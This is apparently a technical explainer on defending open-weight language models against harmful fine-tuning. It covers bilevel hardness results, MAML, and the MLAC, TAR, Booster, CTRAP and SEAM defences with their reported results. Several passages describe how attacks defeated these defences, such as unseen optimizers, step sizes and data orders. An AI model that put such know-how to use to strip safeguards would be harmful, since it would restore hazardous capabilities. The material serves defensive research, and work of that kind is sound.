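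Bilevel problems can be hard even when the follower's problem is easy. If the leader and the follower each have a linear program, the combined problem is NP-complete. Sankaranarayanan and Vatsalya proved that the bilevel problem is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard when the follower minimizes a convex quadratic function over whole numbers, with no other constraints.

### What the defender's objective can look like

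A developer would start from a trained model and follow the slope of the defender's objective rather than search all possible weights. This objective, $\varphi_o(x)$, is the harm after the attacker's least harmful best response. It may have no usable slope, however smooth $P$ and $Q$ are. Bolte and colleagues proved that, even with only three follower variables, any lower semicontinuous function that is finite on a closed set and infinite elsewhere equals $\varphi_o$ for some infinitely differentiable $P$ and $Q$.

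The proof is short. Take any such function $f$. The points on or above its graph form a closed set, and by a theorem of Hassler Whitney there is a smooth function $h$ that is zero on this set and nowhere else. Let the follower minimize $h(x,y)^2$, so that every $y \ge f(x)$ is a best response. Let the leader's objective be $y$ itself. Under friendly ties the follower picks the smallest best response, which is $f(x)$. (The other two variables handle the points where $f$ is infinite.)

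So the defender's objective could be the negative of Thomae's "popcorn" function, which is $-1/b$ at every fraction $a/b$ in lowest terms and 0 at every irrational number. Between 0 and 1 its minimum is at one half, but a defender who tried values of $x$ at random would get 0 with probability one. The objective could also be the Cantor staircase, which climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient method would compute a gradient of zero at almost every point.

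Requiring $P$ and $Q$ to be polynomials rules out these extremes, because $\varphi_o$ then consists of finitely many well-behaved pieces. But $\varphi_o$ can still jump from one piece to the next, even if the follower's problem is convex. Over a bounded box, convex follower problems can produce any lower semicontinuous function made of polynomial pieces, and the game with a jump at 0.5 is a simple example.

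### When gradient methods stay where they are

Suppose the attacker has exactly one best response $y^*(x)$ and it varies smoothly with $x$. The defender can then use the hypergradient, the gradient of $\varphi(x) = P(x, y^*(x))$ that takes the attacker's reaction into account:

$$\nabla\varphi(x) = \nabla_x P - \nabla^2_{xy}Q\,\big[\nabla^2_{yy}Q\big]^{-1}\nabla_y P.$$

The first term is the direct effect of changing the release, and the second is the effect through the attacker's response. In the one-weight model, that response moves by $c/(1+c)$ for each unit the defender moves the weight, where $c$ is the attacker's penalty for moving it.

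The matrix in brackets is the curvature of the attacker's objective. The formula needs its inverse, which doesn't exist if the curvature is zero in some direction. An objective is strongly convex if its curvature is at least some $\mu > 0$ at every point and in every direction. Strict convexity is a weaker condition that allows at most one minimum, but the curvature can be zero there, as it is for $y^4$ at zero.

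Chen, Xu and Zhang (2023), in *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization*, showed how badly things can go without a fixed lower limit on the curvature. In their example the leader has one variable, which starts at 0. The follower has a long chain of variables, also starting at 0, and minimizes

$$Q(y) = \tfrac18\Big(y_1 - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{q}}\Big)^2 + \tfrac18\sum_{j=1}^{q-1}(y_{j+1}-y_j)^2.$$

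The first term pulls $y_1$ towards $1/\sqrt q$, and the others pull each variable towards its neighbours. At the minimum, every variable equals $1/\sqrt q$, but each gradient step extends the effect of the first term by only one variable along the chain. The leader's objective depends on the second half of the chain, and its gradient is zero while those variables are zero.

Suppose the leader makes 100 updates, with 50 follower steps before each. The construction then uses a chain of 10,000 variables. The 5,000 follower steps run out before the pull has moved far enough along the chain to affect the leader's gradient. That gradient is therefore zero at every update, and the leader never moves, even though the true objective is $(x+1)^2/2$, a parabola with its minimum at $-1$. The follower's problem doesn't depend on $x$ here.

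The theorem applies to "zero-respecting" methods, which change a variable only if an earlier gradient had a non-zero entry for it. Chen and colleagues list about a dozen published bilevel algorithms that are zero-respecting on this problem. The chain's length depends on the leader's budget, so the theorem shows only that no fixed budget is enough for all chains. On any fixed chain, a leader who kept going would eventually get a signal.

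### Conditions that make progress possible

The positive results are only about finding an $\epsilon$-stationary point, where the hypergradient has norm less than $\epsilon$. Small changes to the defence barely improve it there, but the best defence may be elsewhere.

Strong convexity makes this goal reachable, with an amount of computation that depends on the curvature. *Lower Bounds and Accelerated Algorithms for Bilevel Optimization* (Ji and Liang, 2021) studies the easy case in which the leader's overall objective is also strongly convex. Let $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ be the lower limits on the curvature of the leader's and the follower's objectives. In the worst case, the usual gradient-based methods need at least on the order of $1/(\sqrt{\mu_x}\,\mu_y)$ computations, ignoring logarithmic factors. The corresponding zero-sum problem needs only $1/\sqrt{\mu_x\mu_y}$. With $\mu_y = 0.01$, the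 difference is a factor of ten. The defender's best move takes more computation to find when the attacker wants something other than maximum harm, which is also why the defender can gain from moving first.

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, or PL, is less demanding. A function $g$ satisfies it if, for some $\mu > 0$ and every $y$,

$$\|\nabla g(y)\|^2 \ge 2\mu\,\big(g(y) - \min g\big).$$

Wherever the loss is above its minimum there has to be a slope, so gradient descent can't get stuck at a bad point. The function may be non-convex and may have a whole valley of equally good minima. Chen and colleagues proved that a simple method works under a version of this condition. It runs two copies of the follower, one minimizing $Q$ and the other minimizing $Q + \sigma P$ for a small $\sigma$. If these end up at $y^*$ and $y_\sigma$, the estimate of the hypergradient is

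$$\nabla_x P(x,y_\sigma) + \frac{\nabla_x Q(x,y_\sigma) - \nabla_x Q(x,y^*)}{\sigma},$$

which takes no second derivatives. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the method needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$ gradient computations with exact gradients, $\epsilon^{-4}$ if only the leader's gradients are noisy, and $\epsilon^{-6}$ if both players' are. The first two rates are the best possible.

PL for the attacker's objective alone isn't enough for this. Suppose the attacker minimizes $\frac12 y_2^2$ and is indifferent to $y_1$, which lies between 0 and 1, while the defender's objective is $x\,y_1$. Breaking ties in the defender's favour gives $y_1 = 0$ for positive $x$ and $y_1 = 1$ for negative $x$, so the defender's objective has a kink at $x = 0$. Chen and colleagues therefore require PL to hold for $Q + \sigma P$ as well, with the same $\mu$ for every small $\sigma$.

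Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity*, found a workable condition between strong and ordinary convexity. A uniformly convex function rises above each of its tangents by at least $\frac{\mu}{p}$ times the distance from the point of tangency raised to the power $p$. With $p = 2$ this is strong convexity, and larger values of $p$ allow the function to be flatter near its minimum. The attacker's best response $y$ can then change sharply with the defender's choice $x$. If the attacker minimises $Q = \frac14 y^4 - y\sin x$, for which $p = 4$, the best response is the cube root of $\sin x$, and moving $x$ from 0 to 0.001 moves the response from 0 to about 0.1. The theorem therefore also requires the defender's objective to change slowly where the response changes fast.

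Their bound is $\epsilon^{-(5p-6)}$, again apart from logarithmic factors. The table compares the guarantees when both players' gradients are noisy. (The methods for strong and uniform convexity also use second derivatives.)

| Condition on the attacker's objective | Bound on computations | Growth for a tenfold smaller $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Strong convexity | $\epsilon^{-4}$ | 10,000 times |
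| PL, also with $\sigma P$ added | $\epsilon^{-6}$ | 1 million times |
| Uniform convexity, $p = 3$ | $\epsilon^{-9}$ | 1 billion times |
| Uniform convexity, $p = 4$ | $\epsilon^{-14}$ | 100 trillion times |

These are upper bounds, and another method might improve on them. Wu and colleagues don't know whether their exponent is the best possible for $p > 2$. Their method also needs the value of $p$ in advance, which a developer may have no way of knowing.

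### An attack that is almost optimal

Computers rarely solve non-convex problems exactly, so a defender will usually work with an attack that is only close to the attacker's best. *On a Computationally Ill-Behaved Bilevel Problem* (Beck, Bienstock and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a small error in the attack leads to a large error in the defence.

Suppose the leader chooses $x_1$ between 1 and 100 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2. The follower chooses several variables, including $u$ between 0 and $x_1$ and $v$ between $-x_2$ and $x_2$. The leader wants to maximize $x_1 - 2u + v$. The follower's true best response always has $u = x_1$ and $v = x_2$, so the leader's payoff is $x_2 - x_1$. The leader should therefore choose $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, for a payoff of 1.

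The follower's incentive to choose $u = x_1$ is extremely weak, though. It is proportional to another variable, which the constraints force to be positive but allow to be tiny. This variable is the last in a chain where each must be at least the square of the one before. The chain starts near one half, so after five squarings the lower bound is about $2 \times 10^{-10}$. A solver that tolerates constraint violations of $10^{-8}$ can set the last variable to zero, which makes the follower appear indifferent about $u$ and $v$. If ties are broken in the leader's favour, the leader then expects $u = 0$ and $v = x_2$, and chooses $x_1 = 100$ and $x_2 = 2$ for a predicted payoff of 102, but the actual payoff is $-98$.

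This happens with only eight follower variables. If the tolerance is tightened to $10^{-16}$, adding a ninth variable brings the problem back. The follower's constraints form a convex set and the exact best response is unique, so the example has none of the usual warning signs. In linear bilevel problems, by contrast, Beck and colleagues show that under reasonable assumptions the error is at most proportional to the tolerance.

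Fine-tuning has no constraints like these, but near-indifference may be enough to make a simulated attack misleading. If the attacker's loss barely changes along some direction in which the harm changes a lot, the simulation can get very close to the lowest possible loss and still give a badly wrong estimate of the harm.

A simplified attacker is safer when there is a limit on how far the real one can differ. Sankaranarayanan and Vatsalya analyse a common shortcut for followers restricted to whole numbers: drop the restriction, find the leader's best choice against the simplified follower, and keep that choice when the real follower responds. The simplified problem can make the leader's position look better or worse than it is. But if the follower's objective is convex and quadratic, the leader's loss from the shortcut has a limit that depends on the number of follower variables and on how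 unequal the curvature is in different directions. Fine-tuning has no comparable limit.

### From worst cases to language models

These results don't prove that defending an actual language model is hard. A hardness theorem rules out a fast method that works on every instance, and the instances in these proofs are number puzzles and artificial chains. Training even a very small neural network to fit its data as well as possible is NP-hard in the worst case, yet companies routinely train enormous ones. Computing the best commitment against several types of follower is also NP-hard, but Letchford and colleagues report that Los Angeles International Airport used an exact method for it to place road checkpoints and plan canine patrols.

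The comparison with ordinary training is only partly reassuring, however. A developer who trains a model can watch the loss fall, and a low loss is enough to show that the training worked. A defence has no such measurement, because it must work against every attack. A bad defence may produce the same test results as a good one until somebody finds an attack that breaks it. The success of gradient descent is therefore decent evidence that developers can find weights that do well against particular attacks, but much weaker evidence that they can find weights that do well against all of them.

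The positive theorems don't settle the matter either, since nobody has shown that fine-tuning a language model meets their conditions. Strong and uniform convexity allow only one minimum, but a neural network's loss normally has many, because swapping two internal units along with their connections (a reparameterization) changes the weights without changing the outputs. A penalty for moving the weights can restore strong convexity. If the curvature of the attacker's loss is never below $-m$, adding $c\,\|y-x\|^2$ is enough once $2c > m$. But real attackers don't include this penalty in their loss, so the guarantee would apply to a hypothetical attacker who prefers to stay near the released weights.

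PL is more plausible because it allows many minima, and researchers have used it to analyse the training of some neural networks. For the bilevel guarantee, PL must also still hold after a small amount of the defender's objective is added to the attacker's. Bolte and colleagues warn that assumptions of this kind are hard to verify in advance and may fail for typical bilevel problems.

Developers can avoid much of the difficulty by modelling the attacker as a fixed procedure, say 500 steps of gradient descent with a given dataset and step size, since real attackers don't find exact minima anyway. The attacked weights are then an ordinary function $A(x)$ of the released ones. If the losses are smooth, so is the harm $P(x, A(x))$, and the chain rule gives its gradient. The question also drops from $\Sigma_2^p$ to NP, because anyone can check a proposed defence by running the procedure. It stays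 in NP for a list of a thousand procedures, as long as the developer can run them all, but the answer then covers only the attacks on the list.

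## How do meta-learned defences simulate the attacker?

A developer can simulate the attacker by treating it as a fixed training procedure and running that procedure while building the defence. After each simulated attack, the developer measures how harmful the resulting model is and adjusts the starting weights so that the next attack is less effective. The tools come from meta-learning, which trains a model to be a good starting point for later training.

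### Training a starting point

In 2017, Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine published model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML. Ordinary training looks for weights that do well on a set of tasks right away. MAML looks for weights that do well after a little fine-tuning on each task separately. With one step of fine-tuning, the objective is

$$\min_x \sum_i f_i\big(x-\alpha\nabla f_i(x)\big),$$

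where $f_i$ is the loss on task $i$ and $\alpha$ is the step size.

A model with a single weight $x$ shows the difference. Its loss is $\frac12(x-1)^2$ on one task and $\frac92(x+1)^2$ on another. Minimizing the sum gives $x=-0.8$, close to the second task's optimum, because the same error adds nine times as much loss there. But one gradient step of size 0.1 closes 90 percent of the gap on the second task and only 10 percent on the first. MAML minimizes the sum after this step, which gives $x=0.8$, close to the optimum of the task that is slower to learn, and relies on fine-tuning for the other.

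The same machinery can look for a starting point from which fine-tuning goes badly. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, tried this with Finn as a co-author. They wanted to make a released model so costly to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker would rather start from scratch. To measure this, they compared the released weights $x$ with random weights $x^r$:

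$$\max_{f\in\mathcal F} M\big(f(x,D_n)\big)-\max_{f\in\mathcal F} M\big(f(x^r,D_n)\big).$$

$D_n$ is a set of $n$ training examples for the harmful task, $f$ is a fine-tuning procedure from the set $\mathcal F$ available to the attacker, and $M$ is performance on the task after fine-tuning. If the difference is zero, the release gives the attacker no advantage at that amount of data. Pushing it below zero would not help the defender, because the attacker can always discard the released weights.

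Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) starts each round with a simulated attacker that fine-tunes the current model on the harmful task for $K$ steps. The defender then updates the starting weights to raise the harmful-task loss, averaged over those steps, while keeping the loss on a desired task low. MLAC also trains the attacker's step size and final layer to keep the simulated attack strong.

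This objective has a loophole when the harmful task has only two possible answers. A model can reach a very high loss by always giving the wrong one, but anyone can then get the right answer by flipping the output. Henderson and colleagues closed the loophole by letting the simulated attacker rescale or reverse the outputs before scoring.

The MLAC experiments used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and a dataset of professional biographies. The desired task was to identify a person's profession, and the harmful one was to identify their gender. All pronouns were replaced with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a randomly initialized model passed 90 percent accuracy at identifying gender after ten examples. Each attacker tried 50 combinations of settings and could train for up to 1,000 steps. A defence that simulated only 16 steps still held attackers to roughly the accuracy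 they would have got by starting from random weights. With no simulated steps, MLAC reduces to an older method that removes information only from the current weights, which made no visible difference after fine-tuning.

That is good evidence that simulating the attack mattered, but the experiment covered one harmful task and a model with about 4 million weights. MLAC also trained directly on the desired task, so the test couldn't show whether the defended model would still learn other harmless tasks easily.

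### One round of TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues applied the idea to a modern chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). In their main experiments, they tried to remove specialist knowledge about biosecurity, chemical security or cybersecurity and prevent attackers from restoring it.

TAR starts with an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't have to resist tampering. When the model reads hazardous text, this safeguard pushes its internal activations towards fixed random vectors, while training on harmless text preserves its other abilities. Then come 750 rounds of tamper-resistance training, each of which goes like this:

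1. Choose a simulated attacker at random from a short list. The biosecurity list had six, which differed in their data and step size.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the current weights as that attacker would, for 64 steps.
3. At several points along the way, compute a tamper-resistance loss on hazardous text that the simulated attacker hasn't trained on.
4. Compute a retain loss on harmless text, using the weights from before the attack. This is the usual prediction loss plus a penalty for internal activations that drift from their values at the start of this phase.
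5. Discard the attacked copy and move the original weights in the direction that lowers a weighted sum of the two losses.

Written as an objective, this is

$$\min_x\;\lambda_T\,\mathbb E_{A\sim\mathcal A}\big[T(A(x))\big]+\lambda_R R(x),$$

where $A(x)$ is the result of running attack $A$ on the weights $x$, $T$ is the tamper-resistance loss, $R$ is the retain loss, and the two $\lambda$s set their relative importance. Compared with the bilevel program, $T$ replaces the harm after the attack, and a list $\mathcal A$ of short training runs replaces the attacker's best response. The objective averages over the list, whereas a real attacker would keep whichever attack worked best.

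The last step needs the gradient of $T(A(x))$ with respect to the original weights. If the attacker takes $K$ plain gradient steps of size $\eta$ on a loss $Q$, passing through weights $x_0=x, x_1,\dots,x_K$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x T(x_K)=\Big[\prod_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(I-\eta\nabla^2Q(x_k)\big)\Big]^{\!\top}\nabla T(x_K).$$

The product in brackets describes how a small change in the starting weights would change the final attacked weights. TAR replaces this product with the identity by writing the attacked weights as $x$ plus a displacement and treating the displacement as a constant. This is a straight-through estimator, and first-order MAML uses the same approximation. The defender computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones. The approximation tends to get worse as the attack gets longer.

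### Why TAR maximizes entropy

The obvious choice for $T$, used in MLAC, is the negative of the attacker's loss. For a language model, that loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a defender who maximizes it can make training diverge. When Tamirisa and colleagues capped it, the attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack but was low again in the later ones, so a real attacker would get past the defence just by continuing to train.

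Tamirisa and colleagues instead chose entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so the maximum entropy is $\ln 128{,}256\approx 11.76$, reached when every token is equally likely. TAR trains the model to have high entropy on hazardous text *after* the attack. With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually failed throughout the 64-step path. They describe the goal as flattening the attacker's loss at a high value, whereas the negated loss mostly raised its starting point.

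It isn't entirely clear why entropy works so much better, given that the negated loss was also capped. Part of the reason is probably that a model can have a high cross-entropy by being confidently wrong, and confident wrong answers can still carry information about the right ones, as with the flipped labels in MLAC. Maximizing entropy instead pushes the model toward assigning every token the same probability, which leaves no confident errors for the attacker to correct.

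High entropy is the wrong goal for a model that is supposed to refuse harmful requests, because a refusal is predictable text. TAR instead uses the loss from direct preference optimization, a common method for training a model to prefer one answer to another. This loss is low if the attacked model still favours a refusal over a harmful answer, but lowering it doesn't necessarily flatten the attacker's loss.

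### What TAR achieved in its own tests

The hazardous-knowledge tests were four-option multiple choice, so guessing gives 25 percent. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 26 attacks on the biosecurity model and 24 on each of the other two, each 500 steps long. The attacks varied in data, optimizer, step size, step-size schedule and batch size, and in whether they trained all the weights or only a small add-on (parameter-efficient fine-tuning). The table gives accuracies in percent. General knowledge is the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, excluding the subjects closest to the hazardous one.

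| | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge, no defence | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| TAR before attacks | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| TAR after attacks, average | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| TAR after the most successful attack | 68 | 38 | 36 |
| General knowledge, no defence | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| General knowledge, TAR | 54.7 | 56.5 | 60.7 |

On average, TAR did far better than the alternatives. Models with four other defences scored between 61 and 66 percent in biosecurity after the same attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues also adapted MLAC to Llama 3, and that model scored 50.6 percent in biosecurity after the attacks, with lower general knowledge than the TAR model.

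But eight of the 26 biosecurity attacks raised accuracy above 40 percent, and the best reached 68 percent, almost as high as with no defence. All eight used an optimizer, step size, schedule or kind of fine-tuning that none of the six simulated attackers had used, although several other attacks with new settings failed. Against the strongest attack in the family, the biosecurity defence mostly failed, while the chemical and cybersecurity defences kept much of their effect.

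Simulating the right attacker during training can make a defence much stronger. When Tamirisa and colleagues left out simulated attackers that trained on harmless and hazardous data in turn, test attacks that combined the two reached 58.7 percent on average. With those attackers included, their average fell to 29.7 percent, and the average over all 26 test attacks fell from 44.9 to 35.2 percent.

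TAR reduced general knowledge by 10.6 points on average. In biosecurity, the initial safeguard alone accounted for 7.6 of the 12.6 points lost. Raising $\lambda_T$, the weight on the tamper-resistance loss, from 1 to 4 lowered accuracy after attacks from 39.9 to 35.2 percent but also lowered general knowledge from 62.5 to 54.7, so a developer might reasonably prefer the lower weight.

Harmless fine-tuning still worked in at least one subject. Training the biosecurity model on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7 to 64.7 percent, while its hazardous knowledge score rose only from 28.1 to 30.1 percent. But where TAR withstood an attack, the attacked model also scored low on general knowledge. The defender may not mind or may even welcome this, but a legitimate user whose data happens to include some hazardous text could end up with a ruined model.

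The refusal results were much weaker. After five attacks, the model complied with about 64 percent of harmful test requests on average, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary Llama model. Before any attack, the defended model was easier to misuse than the ordinary one, complying with 31.4 percent of requests disguised to get past its refusals, compared with 14.7 percent. The defence also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

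### From thousands of steps to hundreds

In the first version of the paper, from August 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues made the stronger claim that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". They had run 28 attacks, most of 1,000 steps and some of 5,000, and the biosecurity model averaged 31.3 percent afterwards, but they reported that parameter-efficient fine-tuning defeated the defence. In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025, they changed the wording to "hundreds of steps", and the standard attack is 500 steps long.

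The main reason for the change was a software fault. Fine-tuning goes through the training examples in a random order, and a widely used library was overriding the random seeds the researchers had set, so the test attackers were trained on their data only in orders that the simulated attackers had already used. Another group, led by Xiangyu Qi, found that resistance at 1,000 steps changed when they shuffled the data differently. Tamirisa and colleagues then fixed the fault and repeated a 1,000-step attack with five different orders. The attacker's loss stayed high for the first 500 steps every time, but after that it varied a lot between orders.

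They also found that the supposedly harmless data in the retain loss contained a good deal of hazardous material, which had left the model open to prompt-only attacks. They cleaned the data and retrained the models. The revised claim is still notable, since 500 steps is almost eight times the length of the simulated attacks. But the data order, which an attacker doesn't need to choose cleverly, was enough to halve the number of steps for which the paper could claim resistance.

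### What it costs to simulate attacks

A TAR run includes 750 simulated attacks of 64 steps each, or 48,000 attack steps in total. That is about a hundred times as many as in a single real attack of 500 steps, not counting the gradients of the two losses.

TAR is meant to resist attacks of every length up to 64 steps, but it runs only one 64-step attack per round and treats the intermediate weights as the results of shorter attacks. Simulating each length separately would take $1+2+\dots+64=2{,}080$ steps per round. To save more time, TAR computes the tamper-resistance loss at only some of the steps, for example every fourth. Because all the attacks in a round follow the same path, they are less varied than separate attacks would be.

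Memory is the main reason to leave out the product in the chain rule. Computing this product exactly requires the curvature of the attacker's loss at every point on the path, so the computer has to store the weights from every step or recompute them later. Eight billion 16-bit weights take up 16 gigabytes, and 64 copies take up about a terabyte. Tamirisa and colleagues used eight graphics processors with a total of 640 gigabytes of memory, which also had to hold gradients and intermediate results. Exact differentiation through a common optimizer such as AdamW would need even more memory, since AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight. With the first-order gradient, TAR can discard each point on the path after adding its gradient to a running total. Even so, Tamirisa and colleagues had to move the defender's optimizer to ordinary computer memory during each simulated attack to make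 room.

Longer simulated attacks seem to help. When Tamirisa and colleagues simulated 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, each increase kept the attacker's loss high for longer in a 1,000-step test. But doubling the length of the simulated attack roughly doubles the compute the defender needs for each of the 750 rounds. An attacker who wants to train for twice as long only has to do so once, and can decide to after seeing the release.

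### Blocking the attack or ruining the model

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) sorts fifteen defences into two kinds. Anchoring defences are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, while self-destruction defences let it learn but are meant to make its general ability collapse in the process. The paper counts both MLAC and TAR as anchoring because they mainly aim to keep the attacker's loss high, even though the MLAC paper is titled *Self-Destructing Models*. Attacked TAR models have low general knowledge, which suggests that the two kinds are not clearly separate in practice.

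Booster is an anchoring defence that simulates only one step. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, add a penalty to ordinary safety training:

$$\min_x\;\ell_{\text{safe}}(x)+\lambda\left[\ell_{\text{harm}}(x)-\ell_{\text{harm}}\!\left(x-\alpha\frac{\nabla\ell_{\text{harm}}(x)}{\|\nabla\ell_{\text{harm}}(x)\|}\right)\right].$$

The bracketed term is the amount by which a single step of length $\alpha$ on harmful data would reduce the harmful loss. Booster makes this drop small, which favours parameters where the harmful loss is nearly flat. With a first-order approximation like TAR's, each update takes three gradient computations.

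The penalty doesn't specify how high the harmful loss should be, though. In the one-weight model from earlier, where the harmful loss is half the squared distance $d$ from the most harmful weight, the drop is $\alpha d-\alpha^2/2$. It is smallest at $d=0$, where the model is already as harmful as it can be. Booster therefore depends on the safety loss to keep the model away from such points, and it needs other regions that are flat but safe.

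Huang and colleagues designed Booster for companies that fine-tune models on their customers' behalf. An attacker can send such a company harmful examples mixed with harmless ones but doesn't control the training. Later tests by a group that included Booster's first author suggest that Booster suits this setting better than open weights. *CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that after an attack with mixed data, Llama 2 7B gave harmful responses to 3.1 percent of test prompts with Booster and 22.7 percent without a defence. When all the data was harmful, the figures were 25.2 and 34.2 percent.

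CTRAP, the defence that Yi and colleagues propose, also simulates one harmful step but trains for a different result:

$$\min_x\;\ell_{\text{safe}}(x)+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{collapse}}\big(x-\alpha\nabla\ell_{\text{harm}}(x)\big).$$

The collapse loss is low if the model predicts the same fixed token whatever the conversation is about. The released model should therefore work normally, while a model that has moved in the harmful direction should produce gibberish. In one example, an attacked CTRAP model replied to a harmful question by starting a normal sentence and then repeating "error" over and over.

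After an attack with 500 harmful examples, 11.3 percent of responses counted as harmful for a CTRAP version of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, compared with 65.5 percent without a defence. After fine-tuning on three harmless tasks, average accuracy with CTRAP was within a point of the undefended models'. CTRAP made safety training 2.8 times slower, a small slowdown compared with TAR's.

But CTRAP works well only if the simulated step is about the right size. In a test with 100 harmful examples, the harmful share was 2.2 percent for $\alpha=0.1$, but 12.2 percent for a step ten times smaller and 10.5 percent for one ten times larger. A company that runs the fine-tuning itself can match the simulated step to its own settings, but a developer who publishes the weights can't. When Zloczower and colleagues trained CTRAP models for longer, harmfulness rose in every run.

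SEAM also aims for self-destruction, but it doesn't simulate an attack at all. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, compute one gradient on harmful data, $g_h$, and another on harmless data, $g_b$, and train the model so that the two point in opposite directions. A small training step of size $\eta$ on harmful data changes the harmless loss by about

$$-\eta\,g_h\cdot g_b,$$

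which is positive when the gradients are opposed. Every step that makes the model more harmful should then also make it less capable. SEAM adds a term that raises the harmful loss, so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage on the way, and another that trains refusals.

Optimizing the angle between two gradients would normally require second derivatives, which are impractical to compute for a large model. Wang and colleagues estimate the effect of these derivatives by shifting the weights slightly, recomputing the gradients and taking the difference. They prove that the estimate's error shrinks roughly in proportion to the shift, although in practice a very small shift introduces rounding errors.

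Unlike Booster and CTRAP, SEAM is designed for an attacker who has the weights and chooses the training settings. On Llama 2 7B, it lowered the average score on four general tests only from 51.6 to 50.8 percent. In the main tests, weak attacks left the model mostly harmless, while the strongest one pushed the general score below 30 percent, close to guessing on some of the tests. Without the term for opposing gradients, attacks hardly affected general ability, so this term seems to cause the collapse.

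Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10 percent while the general score stays above 30. None of the attacks in their main comparison met both conditions. In a separate test, where the attacker used categories of harm that SEAM hadn't trained on, one attack succeeded. This was the mildest attack, which reached 11.7 percent harmfulness, slightly above the threshold, with a general score of 49.7. The undefended model reached 27.1 percent harmfulness under the same attack.

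SEAM's objective compares the gradients only at the current weights, so it does not keep them opposed once an attack has moved the weights, although the effect was still strong after 250 steps in these tests. An attacker can also try to preserve the model's general ability during the attack. When Wang and colleagues mixed 20 percent harmful data into harmless data, the SEAM model kept its general score of about 51 percent, and its harmfulness rose only to 9.5 percent, compared with 76.6 percent for the undefended model. They leave open whether an attack designed to preserve capability would do better.

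## What is lost when the simulated attack is short and approximate?

TAR simulates attacks of 64 steps, while a real attacker may train for thousands. It also uses a first-order gradient, which ignores how the attack would change if the developer released slightly different weights. Both shortcuts save a lot of computation, but either can produce a defence that looks good during training and fails afterwards. How much they weaken the defence depends largely on the curvature of the attacker's loss.

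### The gradient through an attack

As the previous section showed, the exact gradient of the harm $P$ after $K$ attack steps is $\nabla P(x_K)$ multiplied by a factor $(I-\eta H_k)$ for each step. Here $H_k$ is the Hessian of the attacker's loss at step $k$, the matrix of its second derivatives. The factors arise because a small shift $v_k$ in the weights changes the attacker's next gradient by about $H_kv_k$, so the shift after that step is

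$$v_{k+1}=(I-\eta H_k)\,v_k.$$

A first-order method drops all the factors, as if any change in the release would survive the attack in full.

Along a direction where the curvature is a constant $h$, the dropped product is $(1-\eta h)^K$. The table gives the share of a small change in the release left after the attack. A first-order method always sets this share to 1.

| $\eta h$ | After 64 steps | After 1,000 steps |
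|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | practically 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00004 |
| 0.001 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| −0.01 | 1.9 | 21,000 |

A defender who follows the first-order gradient puts too much effort into steep directions, where the attack soon undoes any change, and too little into flat directions, where a change would last.

The first-order gradient can have the wrong sign. Let the attacker's loss be $\frac12 h d^2$, where $d$ is the distance from the most harmful weight, and suppose the curvature $h$ depends on a second weight that the attacker doesn't change. The defender wants this loss to be high after the attack. The first-order gradient treats $d$ as fixed at its value after the attack, so raising $h$ by 1 percent appears to raise the loss by 1 percent. But more curvature also speeds up the attack. If $\eta h=0.01$, the same increase in $h$ actually lowers the loss by 0.3 percent after 64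 steps and by about 17 percent after 1,000.

### How quickly a quadratic attack erases a defence

For the same loss, a short simulation may reveal little about a long attack. With $\eta h=0.01$, each step multiplies the distance by 0.99 and the loss by $0.99^2$. After 64 steps, 28 percent of the initial loss remains, which might encourage a developer who simulates attacks of that length, but after 1,000 steps only about 2 billionths of it remain.

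The developer could try to compensate by starting farther from the harmful weight, but the starting distance would have to be about 12,000 times as large to give the same final loss after 1,000 steps as after 64. That distance would almost certainly ruin the model.

Another option is to make the loss flatter. To keep 25 percent of the loss after 1,000 steps, the developer would have to reduce the curvature by a factor of about 14. But the attack depends only on the product $\eta h$, so an attacker who uses a step size 14 times larger is back to 2 billionths. (High curvature in some other direction might prevent such a large step.)

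### First-order methods can stop in the wrong place

Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2019), in *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms*, analyzed how the first-order shortcut affects convergence in ordinary meta-learning. With enough data, MAML with exact gradients can make the gradient of its objective arbitrarily small. First-order MAML may stall while the norm of that gradient is still of order $\alpha\sigma$, where $\alpha$ is the step size of the simulated fine-tuning and $\sigma$ measures how much the tasks' gradients differ from each other. The full bound also includes the largest curvature as a factor. More data doesn't remove this floor, because it comes from the second-derivative factors that first-order MAML omits rather than from noise.

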